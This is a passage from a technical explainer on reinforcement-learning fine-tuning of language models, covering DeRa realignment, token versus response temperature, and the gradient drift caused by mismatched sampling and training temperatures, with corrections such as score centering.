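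Normalising over all possible responses is impossible for a language model, so their method, DeRa, applies the formula to one token at a time. At each position it runs both models and samples from

softmax( λ z_trained + (1 − λ) z_ref )

Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, and λ = 1 gives the trained model. Values between 0 and 1 strengthen the KL penalty, and values above 1 weaken it.

The token version is only an approximation, even if the trained model is exactly optimal. For a token that leads to a correct answer half the time, the optimum at β = 0.5 multiplies the reference probability by 4.19 before rescaling. DeRa with λ = 2 squares this factor to get 17.6, but the true factor at β = 0.25 is 27.8. For a token that always leads to a correct answer, DeRa's factor and the true factor are both 54.6. With λ above 1, DeRa therefore gives too little weight to tokens whose outcome is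 uncertain.

Liu, Guo and colleagues compared DeRa with models they retrained. In a toy task, they rewarded a small summarisation model for keeping summaries within a length range. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar length distributions. In a more realistic task, they trained a larger summarisation model at β = 0.1 and used DeRa to imitate training at values from 0.2 down to 0.01. A separate language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates were close to those of the retrained models, and both showed that β = 0.1 was too large.

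This is good evidence that DeRa can help to choose β, but weaker evidence that the two methods produce the same distribution, since different sets of summaries can win equally often. DeRa also breaks down at large λ. With a 7-billion-parameter chat model, text at λ = 10 began to lose coherence, possibly because extrapolation magnifies accidental differences between the models. If training made some irrelevant token e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, λ = 10 makes it about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference, before normalising.

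Running two models roughly doubles the time and memory that decoding needs. Averaging the models' weights avoids this but performed worse. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find promising values of β and then retraining only at those. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to imitate the mixed distribution, so the extra computation happens during training.

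### Token temperature in place of response temperature

So far T has applied to whole responses, but real samplers apply it to each token. The two methods give the same distribution for one-token answers but can differ a lot for longer ones.

In the tree where the first token is A or B, A has three possible continuations and B has one. If A has probability 0.6, split equally among its continuations, then the three responses that begin with A each have probability 0.2, and the one that begins with B has probability 0.4.

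Token sampling at T = 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities and normalises them, which raises A's probability from 0.6 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. Response sampling at T = 0.5 squares and normalises the probabilities of the four complete responses instead. The squares are 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16, so A's probability falls to 0.12/0.28 = 0.43.

Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that tempering whole responses generally gives a different distribution from tempering each token. To weight a possible next token, response tempering raises the probability of each full response that continues from it to a power and then adds the results, whereas token tempering adds the probabilities first and then takes the power. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) constructs a two-token case in which the two methods favour different first tokens.

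The difference comes down to one factor per token. Under response tempering, the probability of the next token v is proportional to

π(v | prefix)^(1/T) × Σ_c π(c | prefix, v)^(1/T)

where c runs over all continuations after v. Token tempering leaves out the sum. At T = 0.5, the sum is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 after A and 1 after B. Below temperature one, response tempering therefore favours tokens with predictable continuations, and above one it favours tokens with varied continuations. At T = 2, A's probability is 0.68 with response tempering and 0.55 with token tempering. As T grows without limit, these approach 3/4 and 1/2, the same probabilities that return entropy and loss entropy give when all rewards are equal.

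Token tempering can also change which response is most likely. In the tree, the response that begins with B is most likely at T = 1. Below a token temperature of about 0.37, each response that begins with A is more likely than the one that begins with B. As Slocum and colleagues point out, response tempering never changes the order of responses by likelihood.

The sum over continuations is impossible to compute exactly for long responses, but several methods approximate it. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses a link between the token-tempered and response-tempered distributions to avoid repeated resampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples several candidate responses with token temperature T, gives each an importance weight, and duplicates or drops candidates based on those weights. In the tree, a response through A gets a third of the weight of the response through B. Weighting 0.69 by 1/3 and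 0.31 by 1 changes A's share to 0.43, the correct value. *Power-SMC* proves that, among samplers of this kind, only a token temperature of T makes the weight added at each step independent of which token the sampler drew.

Karan and Du reach the target distribution without training or a reward, using a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that makes a series of random revisions. It writes a block of tokens at a low temperature, then repeatedly picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there. It accepts or rejects each rewrite according to how likely the old and new versions are under the base model and under the sampler that proposed them. In the main experiments, the target is the fourth power of the response probabilities, equivalent to a response temperature of 0.25, and the method makes ten revisions per block.

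The table shows their accuracy scores in per cent on MATH500 and HumanEval, a programming test. The GRPO models trained on mathematics problems only.

| Model | Test | Base model | Low token temperature | Response tempering | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
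| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Response tempering scores 3 to 15 points higher than a low token temperature in every row. But the low token temperature alone provides 60 to 80% of the improvement over the base model, with no extra compute. Karan and Du estimate that their method generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500.

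Results were less favourable in a later test on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the same method to Qwen3-4B-Base, again with the fourth power and ten revisions. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, response tempering scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling at a token temperature of 0.6. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it scored 13.8% against 9.6% for ordinary sampling, a gap of little more than one problem. Greedy decoding scored 13.3% on the same 30 problems. Response tempering also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12% to 22% and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%. This makes sense because a low response temperature favours predictable text, whether or not it is right, and repeated text is highly predictable.

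The case for applying temperature to whole responses rather than single tokens is stronger above temperature one. Slocum and colleagues trained models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with a loss whose optimum reflects both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. For chat, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with β fixed at 0.1 and varied the entropy weight to give response temperatures from 1 to 11. They compared these models with one trained without the entropy bonus and sampled at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5.

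The entropy-trained models offered a better trade-off in all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. When the token sampler also excluded improbable tokens, the entropy-trained models led all methods in only six of the nine. At a token temperature of 1.4, stories often broke down into strings that were not words.

On easy and medium mathematics problems, the model trained without the entropy bonus did best. The bonus helped on hard problems with many attempts. On the hard part of GSM8K, with 128 attempts per problem, the model trained with the bonus beat the one trained without it by 10% and beat token tempering by 4%.

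These experiments support using response temperature to get variety, but they don't support the entropy bonuses in most reinforcement learning runs, which Slocum and colleagues note are usually orders of magnitude smaller than the ones they tested. Most training code also adds loss entropy, which has a different optimum. Each new response temperature requires another training run, whereas a user can change the token temperature at any time.

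### How the sampling temperature changes the strength of β and α

A learner that divides its logits by T usually computes the KL penalty and the entropy bonus from the tempered probabilities too, so the same logits give different penalties at different temperatures. The table shows this for a policy of (0.8, 0.2) and a reference of (0.5, 0.5). Tempering leaves this reference unchanged.

| T | Tempered policy | KL from reference (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
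|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.94, 0.06) | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.06 | 0.64 |

With the same β, the KL penalty is about eight times as large at T = 0.5 as at T = 2. Varying T with β and α fixed therefore changes how much the KL and entropy terms contribute, as well as the variety of the rollouts and the step size.

Without regularisers, the best reward in a matched run is the same at every T. A KL penalty changes this, because the run now has the optimum

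π_T*(y) ∝ π_ref,T(y) exp( r(y)/β )

where π_ref,T is the reference model sampled at token temperature T. If every answer is a single token, the trained logits are z_ref + Tr/β, plus a constant. Sampling from them at temperature one gives the ordinary KL optimum for β/T.

In the three-answer example, a matched run at T = 2 with β = 0.5 produces rollouts with probabilities (0.13, 0.51, 0.36), the same as training at temperature one with α = β = 0.25. Deploying the trained model at temperature one instead gives (0.04, 0.64, 0.32), the same as training at temperature one with β = 0.25 and no entropy bonus. So for one-token answers, doubling the training temperature has exactly the same effect as halving β, as long as the model is deployed at temperature one. If there is an entropy bonus, training at temperature T also has the effect of dividing α by T. Multiplying both coefficients by T cancels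 the effect.

For longer responses, the cancellation is only approximate, because applying a temperature to each token differs from applying it to the distribution over whole responses. Wang and colleagues did not test this cancellation, since their runs used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus.

The code might also temper the policy but not the reference. The policy then incurs a KL penalty even before training starts. Suppose the policy and reference have the same logits and both give (0.8, 0.2) at temperature one. At T = 2, the policy gives (0.67, 0.33), which has a KL divergence of 0.05 nats from the untempered reference. The KL term would push the policy's logits further apart until the tempered policy matched the reference, even if every output earned the same reward.

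Adaptive controllers are affected too, because their targets apply to whatever quantity the code measures. With two tokens, a controller that targets 0.50 nats of entropy at T = 2 meets its target when the tempered policy is (0.8, 0.2). At T = 1, the same logits give (0.94, 0.06), which has an entropy of only 0.22 nats.

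## Why is the gradient biased when sampling and training use different temperatures?

When rollouts come from the tempered policy π_T but the training code differentiates log π, the expected update contains an extra term called drift. Drift moves the policy towards π_T after prefixes where the average advantage is positive, and away from it where the average is negative. A group-mean baseline cancels drift only when responses are one token long.

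### A reward with nothing to learn

Suppose a faulty scorer gives every response a reward of 1, and the code subtracts no baseline. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) uses this case because there is nothing to learn, so the average update should be zero. When responses are sampled exactly from π, it is zero, because ∇log π averages to zero under π at every prefix. For the same reason, adding a constant to every advantage leaves the average update unchanged, which is called baseline invariance.

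Now let the tokens come from μ = π_T while the learner still differentiates log π. The average becomes

Σ_v μ_v ∇log π_v = −∇KL(μ ‖ π), with μ held fixed

which Wang and colleagues note is zero only when μ = π. A step in this direction brings the policy closer to the sampler. It is the same step that supervised fine-tuning would take, on average, if it used the sampler's output as its training text.

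Suppose every token earns a reward of 1. In units of the learning rate, sampling a token raises its logit by 1 and lowers each token's logit by that token's own probability under the policy. The logit of token v therefore changes on average by μ_v − π_v, where μ is the distribution used for sampling and π is the policy used in training. If the policy is (0.8, 0.2) at a training temperature of 1, the likelier token's logit changes by 0.94 − 0.80 = +0.14 when sampling at T = 0.5 and by 0.67 − 0.80 = −0.13 when sampling at T = 2. Although this reward carries no information about which token is better, it sharpens the policy at T = 0.5 and flattens it at T = 2.

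### Separating signal from drift

Real advantages differ between tokens. Let A_v be the average advantage of the responses that continue with token v, and let Ā = Σ_u μ_u A_u be the average over all continuations. Averaging the logit changes over draws from μ gives

μ_v A_v − Ā π_v = μ_v (A_v − Ā) + Ā (μ_v − π_v)

The term μ_v (A_v − Ā) is the matched direction, which Marek and Ryabinin call the signal. It compares each token with the alternatives, and a learner that divided its logits by T would make this update multiplied by 1/T. The term Ā (μ_v − π_v) is the drift. It depends on the advantages only through their average, so it contains no information about which token was better.

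When the two temperatures differ, the baseline changes the expected update, because the drift depends on Ā. In the two-token example, only token B, with probability 0.2, earns a reward of 1. With exact sampling, B's logit rises by 0.16 on average, whatever the baseline. With sampling at T = 0.5, the average rise is 0.047 with no baseline and 0.075 with a baseline of 0.2. A baseline of 0.06, the mean reward under the sampler, makes Ā zero and removes the drift, and the average rise is then 0.055.

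Drift can also outweigh the signal. If A's reward is 1 and B's is 1.1, exact sampling without a baseline raises B's logit by 0.016. Sampling at T = 0.5 gives a signal of only 0.006 and a drift of −0.142, which together lower B's logit by 0.14 and move the policy away from the better answer.

### A moving target

If the sampler's probabilities stayed at (0.94, 0.06), a policy trained with a constant positive advantage would settle there, just as supervised fine-tuning on a fixed teacher stops once the policy matches the teacher. But training software copies the learner's new weights to the sampler, so the sampler's probabilities change too. When the policy reaches odds of 16 to 1, a sampler at T = 0.5 has odds of 256 to 1. The policy keeps moving toward a sharper version of itself until it is almost deterministic.

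Marek and Ryabinin argue that this feedback can let small differences between sampler and learner ruin a long training run. They study samplers that differ from the learner because of low-precision arithmetic, added noise or outdated weights. The algebra is the same for temperature, except that a temperature below one always makes the sampler sharper than the policy and a temperature above one always makes it flatter.

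Training only on successful responses, without a baseline, is especially prone to this bias because Ā is never negative. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* trains this way and reports that sampling at 0.3 or 0.6 shortened responses too much and sometimes led to collapse, while runs at 1.2 and 1.5 failed to converge. It attributes these problems to the mismatch between the sampler and the policy, which fits this explanation. However, its standard setup also discarded improbable tokens, so even its stable runs at T = 1 did not sample exactly from the policy.

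### Why one-token tasks escape

If every response is a single token, all the responses in a group share one prefix, the prompt. The group's total update to the logit of token v is

Σ_i A_i ( 1[y_i = v] − π_v ) = Σ_i A_i 1[y_i = v] − π_v Σ_i A_i

where 1[y_i = v] is 1 if response i is the token v and 0 otherwise. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the last term vanishes and takes the learner's probabilities with it. A matched learner would make the same update multiplied by 1/T. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not affect this, because the advantages still sum to zero. A quick test on one-token answers will therefore not reveal a mismatch.

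A baseline averaged over the whole batch does not give the same protection. Suppose the sampler succeeds 90% of the time on an easy prompt and 10% of the time on a hard one. The batch mean is 0.5, so advantages average +0.4 on the easy prompt and −0.4 on the hard one, which causes drift in opposite directions on the two prompts.

### Why long responses do not

In longer responses, the whole group shares a prefix only at the first token. The responses then diverge, and most prefixes soon occur in only one response. At such a prefix, there is no other response whose advantage could offset that response's advantage.

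Suppose the first token of a response is a good opening or a bad one, each with probability 0.5, and it alone determines the reward, which is 1 after a good opening and 0 after a bad one. Every later token is a choice between two synonyms with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The expected baseline is 0.5, so every later token has an advantage of +0.5 after a good opening and −0.5 after a bad one.

The choice of synonym does not affect the reward, so the reward provides no signal at the later positions. But the logits still drift whenever T differs from one. The table shows the average change in the more likely synonym's logit each time a response reaches one of these choices.

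| Sampling temperature | After the good opening | After the bad opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.07 |

Training on samples drawn at T = 0.5 makes the policy's wording less random after good openings and more random after bad ones. Sampling at T = 2 has the opposite effect. In a response of 1,001 tokens, this effect occurs at 1,000 positions, and only the remaining position provides a useful learning signal.

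Marek and Ryabinin point out that group centring makes the advantages sum to zero over the responses to a prompt, but drift arises at each prefix. A prefix that makes success more likely than usual has a positive Ā, and one that contains a mistake usually has a negative Ā. Group centring keeps drift smaller than with raw rewards of 0 and 1, but cannot remove it at prefixes where the chance of success has changed.

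A baseline equal to the expected reward from each prefix would remove the drift. In the example, this baseline would be 1 after the good opening and 0 after the bad one, so every later token would have an advantage of zero. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to estimate such a baseline. An accurate critic would therefore prevent drift in a mismatched run, but GRPO doesn't have one.

Han and Hu (2026) give the general formula in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. If the aim is the covariance between the reward and the gradient of the whole response's log-probability, the group-mean baseline is enough. If the aim is to give each token credit only for its own effect on the reward, the expected update contains an extra term:

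Cov( R, Σ_t s̄_t ), where s̄_t = Σ_v μ_v ∇log π_v at the t-th prefix

R is the response's reward, and each s̄_t points towards the sampler. For one-token responses, s̄ is the same for every response, so its covariance with the reward is zero. For longer responses, the reward is usually related to the response's prefixes, so the covariance is not zero.

### Does drift cancel across a batch?

A real network shares parameters between prefixes, so sharpening the policy after good openings and flattening it after bad ones could partly cancel. Wang and colleagues show that the balance between the two depends on response lengths and on how certain the policy is.

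Many training programs weight every token in a group equally, so a long response counts for more than a short one. The average advantage per token, which Wang and colleagues call the net advantage, is then

N = Σ_i L_i A_i / Σ_i L_i

where L_i is the length of response i. With a group-mean baseline this equals Cov(r, L) / L̄, the covariance between reward and length divided by the average length. Suppose a group has two correct responses of 500 tokens and two wrong ones of 1,500. Their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, which sum to zero over the responses, but N is −0.25. On balance, the group pushes the policy away from the sampler.

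Some software excludes responses that reach the length limit from the loss but still counts them as failures in the group mean. If the two wrong responses above had reached the limit, only the correct ones would remain in the loss, each with an advantage of +0.5. N would then be +0.5, and the same four rollouts would pull the policy towards the sampler instead.

Averaging the loss within each response first, then across responses, makes N zero if every response stays in the loss. Drift can remain, because its size depends on the next-token probabilities. Suppose that in the example with two openings, the later choices have probabilities (0.8, 0.2) after the good opening and (0.99, 0.01) after the bad one. At T = 0.5, drift raises the likelier token's logit by 0.07 after the good opening and lowers it by 0.005 after the bad one, even though all the responses have the same length. Wang and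 colleagues construct a similar case with a sampler that always takes the likeliest token.

### The sign law

The examples so far suggest that a positive average advantage makes the policy more certain if the sampler is sharper than the policy, and less certain if the sampler is flatter. Wang and colleagues prove this for any vocabulary size. They define a sampler as sharper than the policy if the ratio μ_v/π_v never falls as π_v rises, and as flatter if the ratio never rises. For temperature sampling, the ratio is proportional to π_v^(1/T − 1), so the sampler is sharper at any temperature below one and flatter at any temperature above one. Truncated sampling, which discards the least probable tokens and rescales the rest, is also sharper.

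For a small step with learning rate η and a constant advantage c, the expected change in entropy is

ΔH ≈ −η c δ(μ), where δ(μ) = Σ_v (μ_v − π_v) u_v and u_v = π_v ( log π_v + H )

The formula multiplies the drift in each logit by the slope of the entropy with respect to that logit, which is −u_v. The sum δ(μ) is the sharpness gap. By the sign law, δ is positive if the sampler is sharper than the policy and negative if it is flatter, provided the policy is not uniform and gives every token some probability. For the policy (0.8, 0.2), the gap is 0.063 at T = 0.5 and −0.059 at T = 2. With η = 0.1 and c = 1, entropy falls by about 0.006 nats at T = 0.5 and rises by about 0.006 nats at T = 2.

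The law is obvious for two tokens but needs a proof for more. Raising the logit of a rare token raises entropy, but for a very rare token the effect is close to zero. A sharper sampler draws rare tokens more often relative to very rare ones, and with a positive advantage that part of the shift raises entropy. The proof has to show that this increase never outweighs the decrease from the rest of the shift.

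Under truncated sampling, the gap is the probability of the discarded tokens multiplied by the average u of the kept tokens minus that of the discarded ones. The quantity u is positive for tokens with probability above e^(−H) and negative for those below. If the sampler keeps every token above this threshold, all the discarded tokens have negative u, and the kept tokens must have a positive average because the average over the whole policy is never negative. If the sampler discards some tokens above the threshold, every kept token is above it, where u rises with probability, so each has a u at least as large as that of any discarded token. The gap is positive in both cases.

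The proof then shows that every sharper sampler is a mixture of truncated ones. For example, sampling at T = 0.5 from (0.8, 0.2) is the same as sampling from the policy itself 29% of the time and taking the likelier token the other 71%. A mixture's gap is the weighted average of the gaps of its parts. Exact sampling has a gap of zero and every truncation that removes a token has a positive gap, so the mixture's gap is positive. A flatter sampler is a mixture of samplers that keep only the least probable tokens, so its gap is negative.

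Wang and colleagues also checked the law numerically on more than 19,000 distributions, about a quarter of which they designed to be difficult. The only violation was smaller than 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

### What the law leaves open

The law covers only the entropy change that comes from a constant advantage. The signal also changes entropy, usually lowering it when the model is already confident in the right answers. So a run at T = 0.5 with a negative net advantage can still lose entropy overall.

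The proof also assumes independent logits at every prefix and plain gradient steps small enough that second-order effects are negligible. Adam can reverse the sign at individual prefixes. The law does not cover high temperature combined with truncation. Such a sampler favours the rarer tokens among those it keeps but never draws the rarest ones, so the sign of its gap depends on the policy.

The size of the drift changes as the policy moves. Suppose the likelier of two tokens has a probability of 0.99, the sampler uses T = 0.5, and the advantage is always −1. At first, each draw lowers that token's logit by only 0.01 on average. Once its probability has fallen to 0.8, each draw lowers the logit by 0.14 on average. The drift away from the sharper sampler therefore speeds up until the policy is close to uniform. With an advantage of +1, the drift raises the token's probability instead, and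 slows as that probability approaches 1.

Wang and colleagues solve a similar model exactly for a sampler that keeps a fixed number of tokens. When the advantage is constant and negative, the tokens that the sampler never draws reach half of the policy's probability in a finite time. When the advantage is constant and positive, their share shrinks only as 1/t, where t is training time.

This asymmetry matters most where the model is confident. A choice between two options with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 has 0.06 nats of entropy, so it can lose at most 0.06 but gain up to 0.64. If half of such positions have a positive average advantage and half a negative one, entropy can rise much more than it can fall. In the model that Wang and colleagues solve, total entropy can fall at first and rise later.

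### Does the bias change the final policy?

Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, a policy that never fails stays that way even when sampling and training use different temperatures. Changing the temperature cannot make a response possible if the policy gives it zero probability, so the sampler never produces a failure either. All rewards are then equal, which makes every group-relative advantage zero, and with it both the gradient and its bias.

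The bias does affect which perfect policy the run approaches. In the example with two openings, the policy initially chooses one synonym 80% of the time and the other 20%. With independent logits and small steps, matched training leaves this split unchanged on average while the policy learns to use the good opening. By the time the policy picks the good opening 99% of the time, mismatched sampling has raised the likelier synonym's share to about 88% at T = 0.5, or lowered it to about 70% at T = 2. All three runs earn almost the same reward but differ in how varied their correct responses are. If some failures persist, as they do in most real tasks, the advantages never vanish and the drift continues.

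With a KL penalty, whether an optimal policy drifts depends on where the code applies the penalty. Cao and colleagues show that an optimal policy trained on data from a different, fixed sampler does not drift if the code subtracts the penalty from the reward and uses the mean of the result as the baseline. At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every response (0.54 in the three-answer example with β = 0.5), so every advantage is zero and the drift is zero at any sampling temperature. The updates on the way to the optimum are still biased.

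The same reasoning applies to an entropy bonus inside the return, since r − α log π is also constant at its optimum. Both results depend on the baseline. Without one, all three answers in the KL example would have an advantage of 0.54. Sampling at T = 0.5 would then raise the logit of B, the most likely answer, by 0.09 per draw and move the policy away from its optimum. Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline by a constant pulls the policy towards the sampler. They consider this caution useful when learning from a fixed set of responses, but if the sampler is always sharper than the policy, the policy is pulled towards a distribution that changes as it does.

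If the KL penalty or entropy bonus is a separate term in the loss, as it is in GRPO, a temperature mismatch can change the final policy even in a one-token task with no drift. This is because the sampler's probabilities weight the reward part of the update, while the policy's own probabilities determine the regulariser. For a task with one wrong answer (reward 0) and one correct answer (reward 1), the table shows the probability of the correct answer at which the reward and regulariser parts of the update balance. In this example, the code computes the penalty or bonus exactly from the untempered policy, and the reference policy for the KL penalty gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2.

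| Sampling temperature | KL penalty, β = 0.5 | Entropy bonus, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.74 | approaches 1 |

At T = 2, the entropy bonus doesn't keep the policy from becoming deterministic. When the wrong answer has a small probability ε, the sampler still draws it with probability about √ε, and the pressure against it is also about √ε. The bonus shrinks almost in proportion to ε, so it is always too weak to offset that pressure. Someone who raises the sampling temperature to add variety, without applying it in the learner, can therefore make the entropy bonus ineffective. The KL penalty is only just strong enough at T = 2. If random variation raised the correct answer's probability above about 0.80, the policy would continue towards certainty even with the KL penalty.

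## What have experiments found when the temperatures differ, and what corrects it?

In controlled runs on a 2-billion-parameter model, sampling at one temperature and training at another raised or lowered entropy, depending on how the run treated responses that hit the length limit. Dividing the learner's logits by the sampling temperature removed nearly all of this effect. Few other experiments isolate temperature. The clearest evidence of harm to accuracy comes from truncated sampling, which creates the same kind of bias.

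### An early warning

OpenAI's 2019 code for training on human preferences divides the logits by the sampling temperature before computing log-probabilities. Hugging Face's guide lists this step first among its details for training the policy. In an informal test without it, the KL rose faster than expected and performance fell. The guide doesn't give figures or the number of runs, so the test doesn't establish how large or consistent the effect is.

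Part of the rise in KL may have been a measurement error. PPO code usually estimates the KL by averaging log(π/π_ref) over the sampled tokens, which is correct only if the tokens come from π. Suppose training has moved a policy from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.1), a KL of 0.037 nats. A sampler at T = 0.7 draws the likelier token 96% of the time, which raises the average log ratio to 0.084. If the code also applies T = 0.7 to both distributions when it computes the ratio, the estimate is 0.039. A mismatched run can therefore subtract more than twice the intended penalty from the reward, which could hurt performance even without drift.

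### A controlled test at 0.7 and 1.2

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on problems from the MATH dataset, with 16 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. They used the group mean as the baseline, made one update per batch and left out KL and entropy terms. The learner always computed log-probabilities at temperature 1.0, while the sampler ran at 0.7, 1.0 or 1.2.

About 30% of responses reached the limit of 2,048 tokens without an answer. Training code can either mask such responses, which counts them as zero in the group mean but leaves them out of the loss, or fail them, which keeps them in the loss as wrong answers.

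Before every update, Wang and colleagues measured the policy's entropy at temperature one on the same 64 responses to held-out prompts, so any change in entropy came from the policy rather than from different text. The table gives the average change per step over 10 to 15 steps, in thousandths of a nat.

| Sampling temperature | Over-length responses masked | Over-length responses failed | Failed, with a length-weighted baseline |
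|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −13.5 | +20.3 | +4.3 |
| 1.0 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| 1.2 | +21.5 | −11.6 | −6.6 |

Entropy started at about 0.30 nats, so a slope of +20 (0.02 nats per step) would double it in 15 steps. At T = 0.7, masking lowered entropy and failing raised it. At T = 1.2, both effects reversed. With exact sampling, the choice between masking and failing made almost no difference.

There were only two random seeds at 0.7 and three at 1.2, but the results were similar across seeds at each temperature. The gap between masking and failing was −35.2 and −32.6 at the lower temperature, and between +32.4 and +34.3 at the higher one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear how far the result generalises, since the temperature runs cover one model and one dataset, last at most 15 steps and have reported results for entropy but not accuracy. Masking and failing would also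 differ less in a run with few over-length responses.

Raising the sampling temperature to keep a model's output varied can make the underlying policy less random. This happened in the runs at 1.2 when the learner did not apply the temperature and over-length responses counted as failures.

### Net advantage

Masking and failing have opposite effects because they change the net advantage, which is the average advantage over all tokens in the loss. According to the sign law, a positive net advantage lowers entropy at T = 0.7 and raises it at T = 1.2, and a negative one does the reverse.

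With masking, the net advantage of a group is

N = Cov_M(r, L) / L̄_M + (m/G) r̄_M

where G is the group size, m is the number of masked responses, and M is the set of responses that stay in the loss. The covariance between reward and length, the mean length L̄_M and the mean reward r̄_M all refer to that set. The last term is never negative when rewards are 0 or 1. It arises because masked responses lower the group mean but do not contribute the negative advantages that would balance the positive ones. Dropping them before computing the mean would remove the term.

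In runs on the same model with truncated sampling, the net advantage averaged about +0.30 with masking and −0.08 with failing. The average with failing is negative because long responses are wrong more often.

A length-weighted baseline makes the net advantage exactly zero:

b = Σ_i L_i r_i / Σ_i L_i

For two correct responses of 500 tokens and two wrong ones of 1,500, b is 0.25 instead of the group mean of 0.5. This baseline moved the slope closer to zero, from +20.3 to +4.3 at T = 0.7, but only from −11.6 to −6.6 at T = 1.2 (last column of the table).

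Some drift remains because the sampler and the policy differ more at some prefixes than at others. Wrong responses pass through more prefixes where the model is unsure of the next token, and the two tend to differ more there. The push away from the sampler after failures therefore outweighs the pull towards it after successes, even though the advantages balance over the tokens. Wang and colleagues call this the gap covariance. They measured it only under truncated sampling, but the slopes that remain at 0.7 and 1.2 have the signs it would produce.

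At T = 0.7, failing moved entropy more than masking did, even though failing probably had a much smaller net advantage. The gap covariance may also explain this, because it adds to the effect of failing and opposes that of masking. Masking also removes the longest responses, where the sampler and the policy differ most.

### Smaller tests of mismatched temperatures

Drift could also explain why, of the five sampling temperatures in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, only 1.0 gave stable training. At 1.2 and 1.5, the loss rose throughout training, as it would if drift kept flattening the policy and lowering the probabilities of the responses it trained on. But temperature also changes which responses the method trains on, because it keeps only correct ones of up to 3,500 tokens. A run that used 0.6 for both sampling and the learner's probabilities would show how much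 of the damage comes from the mismatch. Even at 1.0, training collapsed after about 250 steps when the method divided each response's loss by that response's length instead of by the longest length in the batch.

*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou et al., 2026) varied the temperature in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes the responses and a stronger teacher scores each token. The score is the token's log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student. With a Qwen3-1.7B student, lowering the teacher's temperature to 0.2 reduced the student's performance on AIME 2024, and so did using 0.8 for both models.

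Neither setting isolates the effect of a gap between sampler and learner, because a teacher at 0.2 gives the student a sharper distribution to imitate and a student at 0.8 writes less varied responses. Liu and colleagues also describe training with this student as highly unstable, with early gains fading even in the best runs. The experiment supports leaving both temperatures at 1 in distillation, but it is weak evidence about drift.

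### Applying the temperature in the learner

The simplest correction is to match the temperatures by dividing the learner's logits by the sampling temperature, T. This removes the drift at every prefix, so the net advantage no longer matters.

Wang and colleagues found that at T = 0.7, this correction left 2% of the gap between masking and failing. The remaining gap is about 0.0007 nats per step, the same size as the gap under exact sampling. They report the test only at T = 0.7, although the algebra is the same at T = 1.2.

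After the correction, the length limit and the choice of baseline no longer raise or lower entropy on their own. Learning from the rewards still changes entropy.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin remove drift by a different route, called score centering. The score of a token v is the gradient of its log-probability, s_v = ∇log π(v). Under a sampler μ, the scores at a prefix average to

s̄ = Σ_v μ_v s_v

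Score centering subtracts this average from the score of the sampled token y before multiplying by the advantage:

update = A ( s_y − s̄ )

A constant advantage now gives an average update of zero, whatever the sampler. With real rewards, only the signal remains.

When temperature is the only difference between sampler and learner, score centering is almost the same as dividing the logits by T. The normalising term in the softmax is the same for every token, so it cancels:

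s_y − s̄ = ∇z_y − Σ_v μ_v ∇z_v

Dividing the learner's logits by T gives this same gradient divided by T. In the two-token example where B has probability 0.2 and earns the only reward, sampling at T = 0.5 with score centering raises B's logit by 0.055 on average. Dividing the learner's logits by 0.5 instead raises it by 0.11. The two corrections differ only in step size, and Adam largely removes that difference. Score centering therefore also trains the tempered policy, even though the code never divides the learner's logits.

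In code, score centering is an extra term in the loss:

loss = −A ( log π(y) − Σ_v [μ_v] log π(v) )

The square brackets mean that the optimiser treats μ_v as a constant. Computing the sum requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. If temperature is the only mismatch, the learner can compute these probabilities from its own logits. Otherwise the sampler has to record them, which takes about 20 terabytes of storage for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 152,000.

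Marek and Ryabinin avoid this cost by recording only the 128 most likely tokens at each position. For the rest, they use the learner's probabilities, rescaled to match the total that the sampler gives to those tokens. If H is the set of recorded tokens and ρ is the rescaling factor, the loss becomes

loss = −A ( log π(y) − Σ_{v in H} [μ_v − ρ π(v)] log π(v) )

This version matched the exact one in all the tests, even with 32 recorded tokens, and training took at most about 1% longer than with the other methods.

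### Does removing drift stabilise training?

Marek and Ryabinin's experiments tested whether drift is what makes a mismatch harmful, though they did not vary the temperature.

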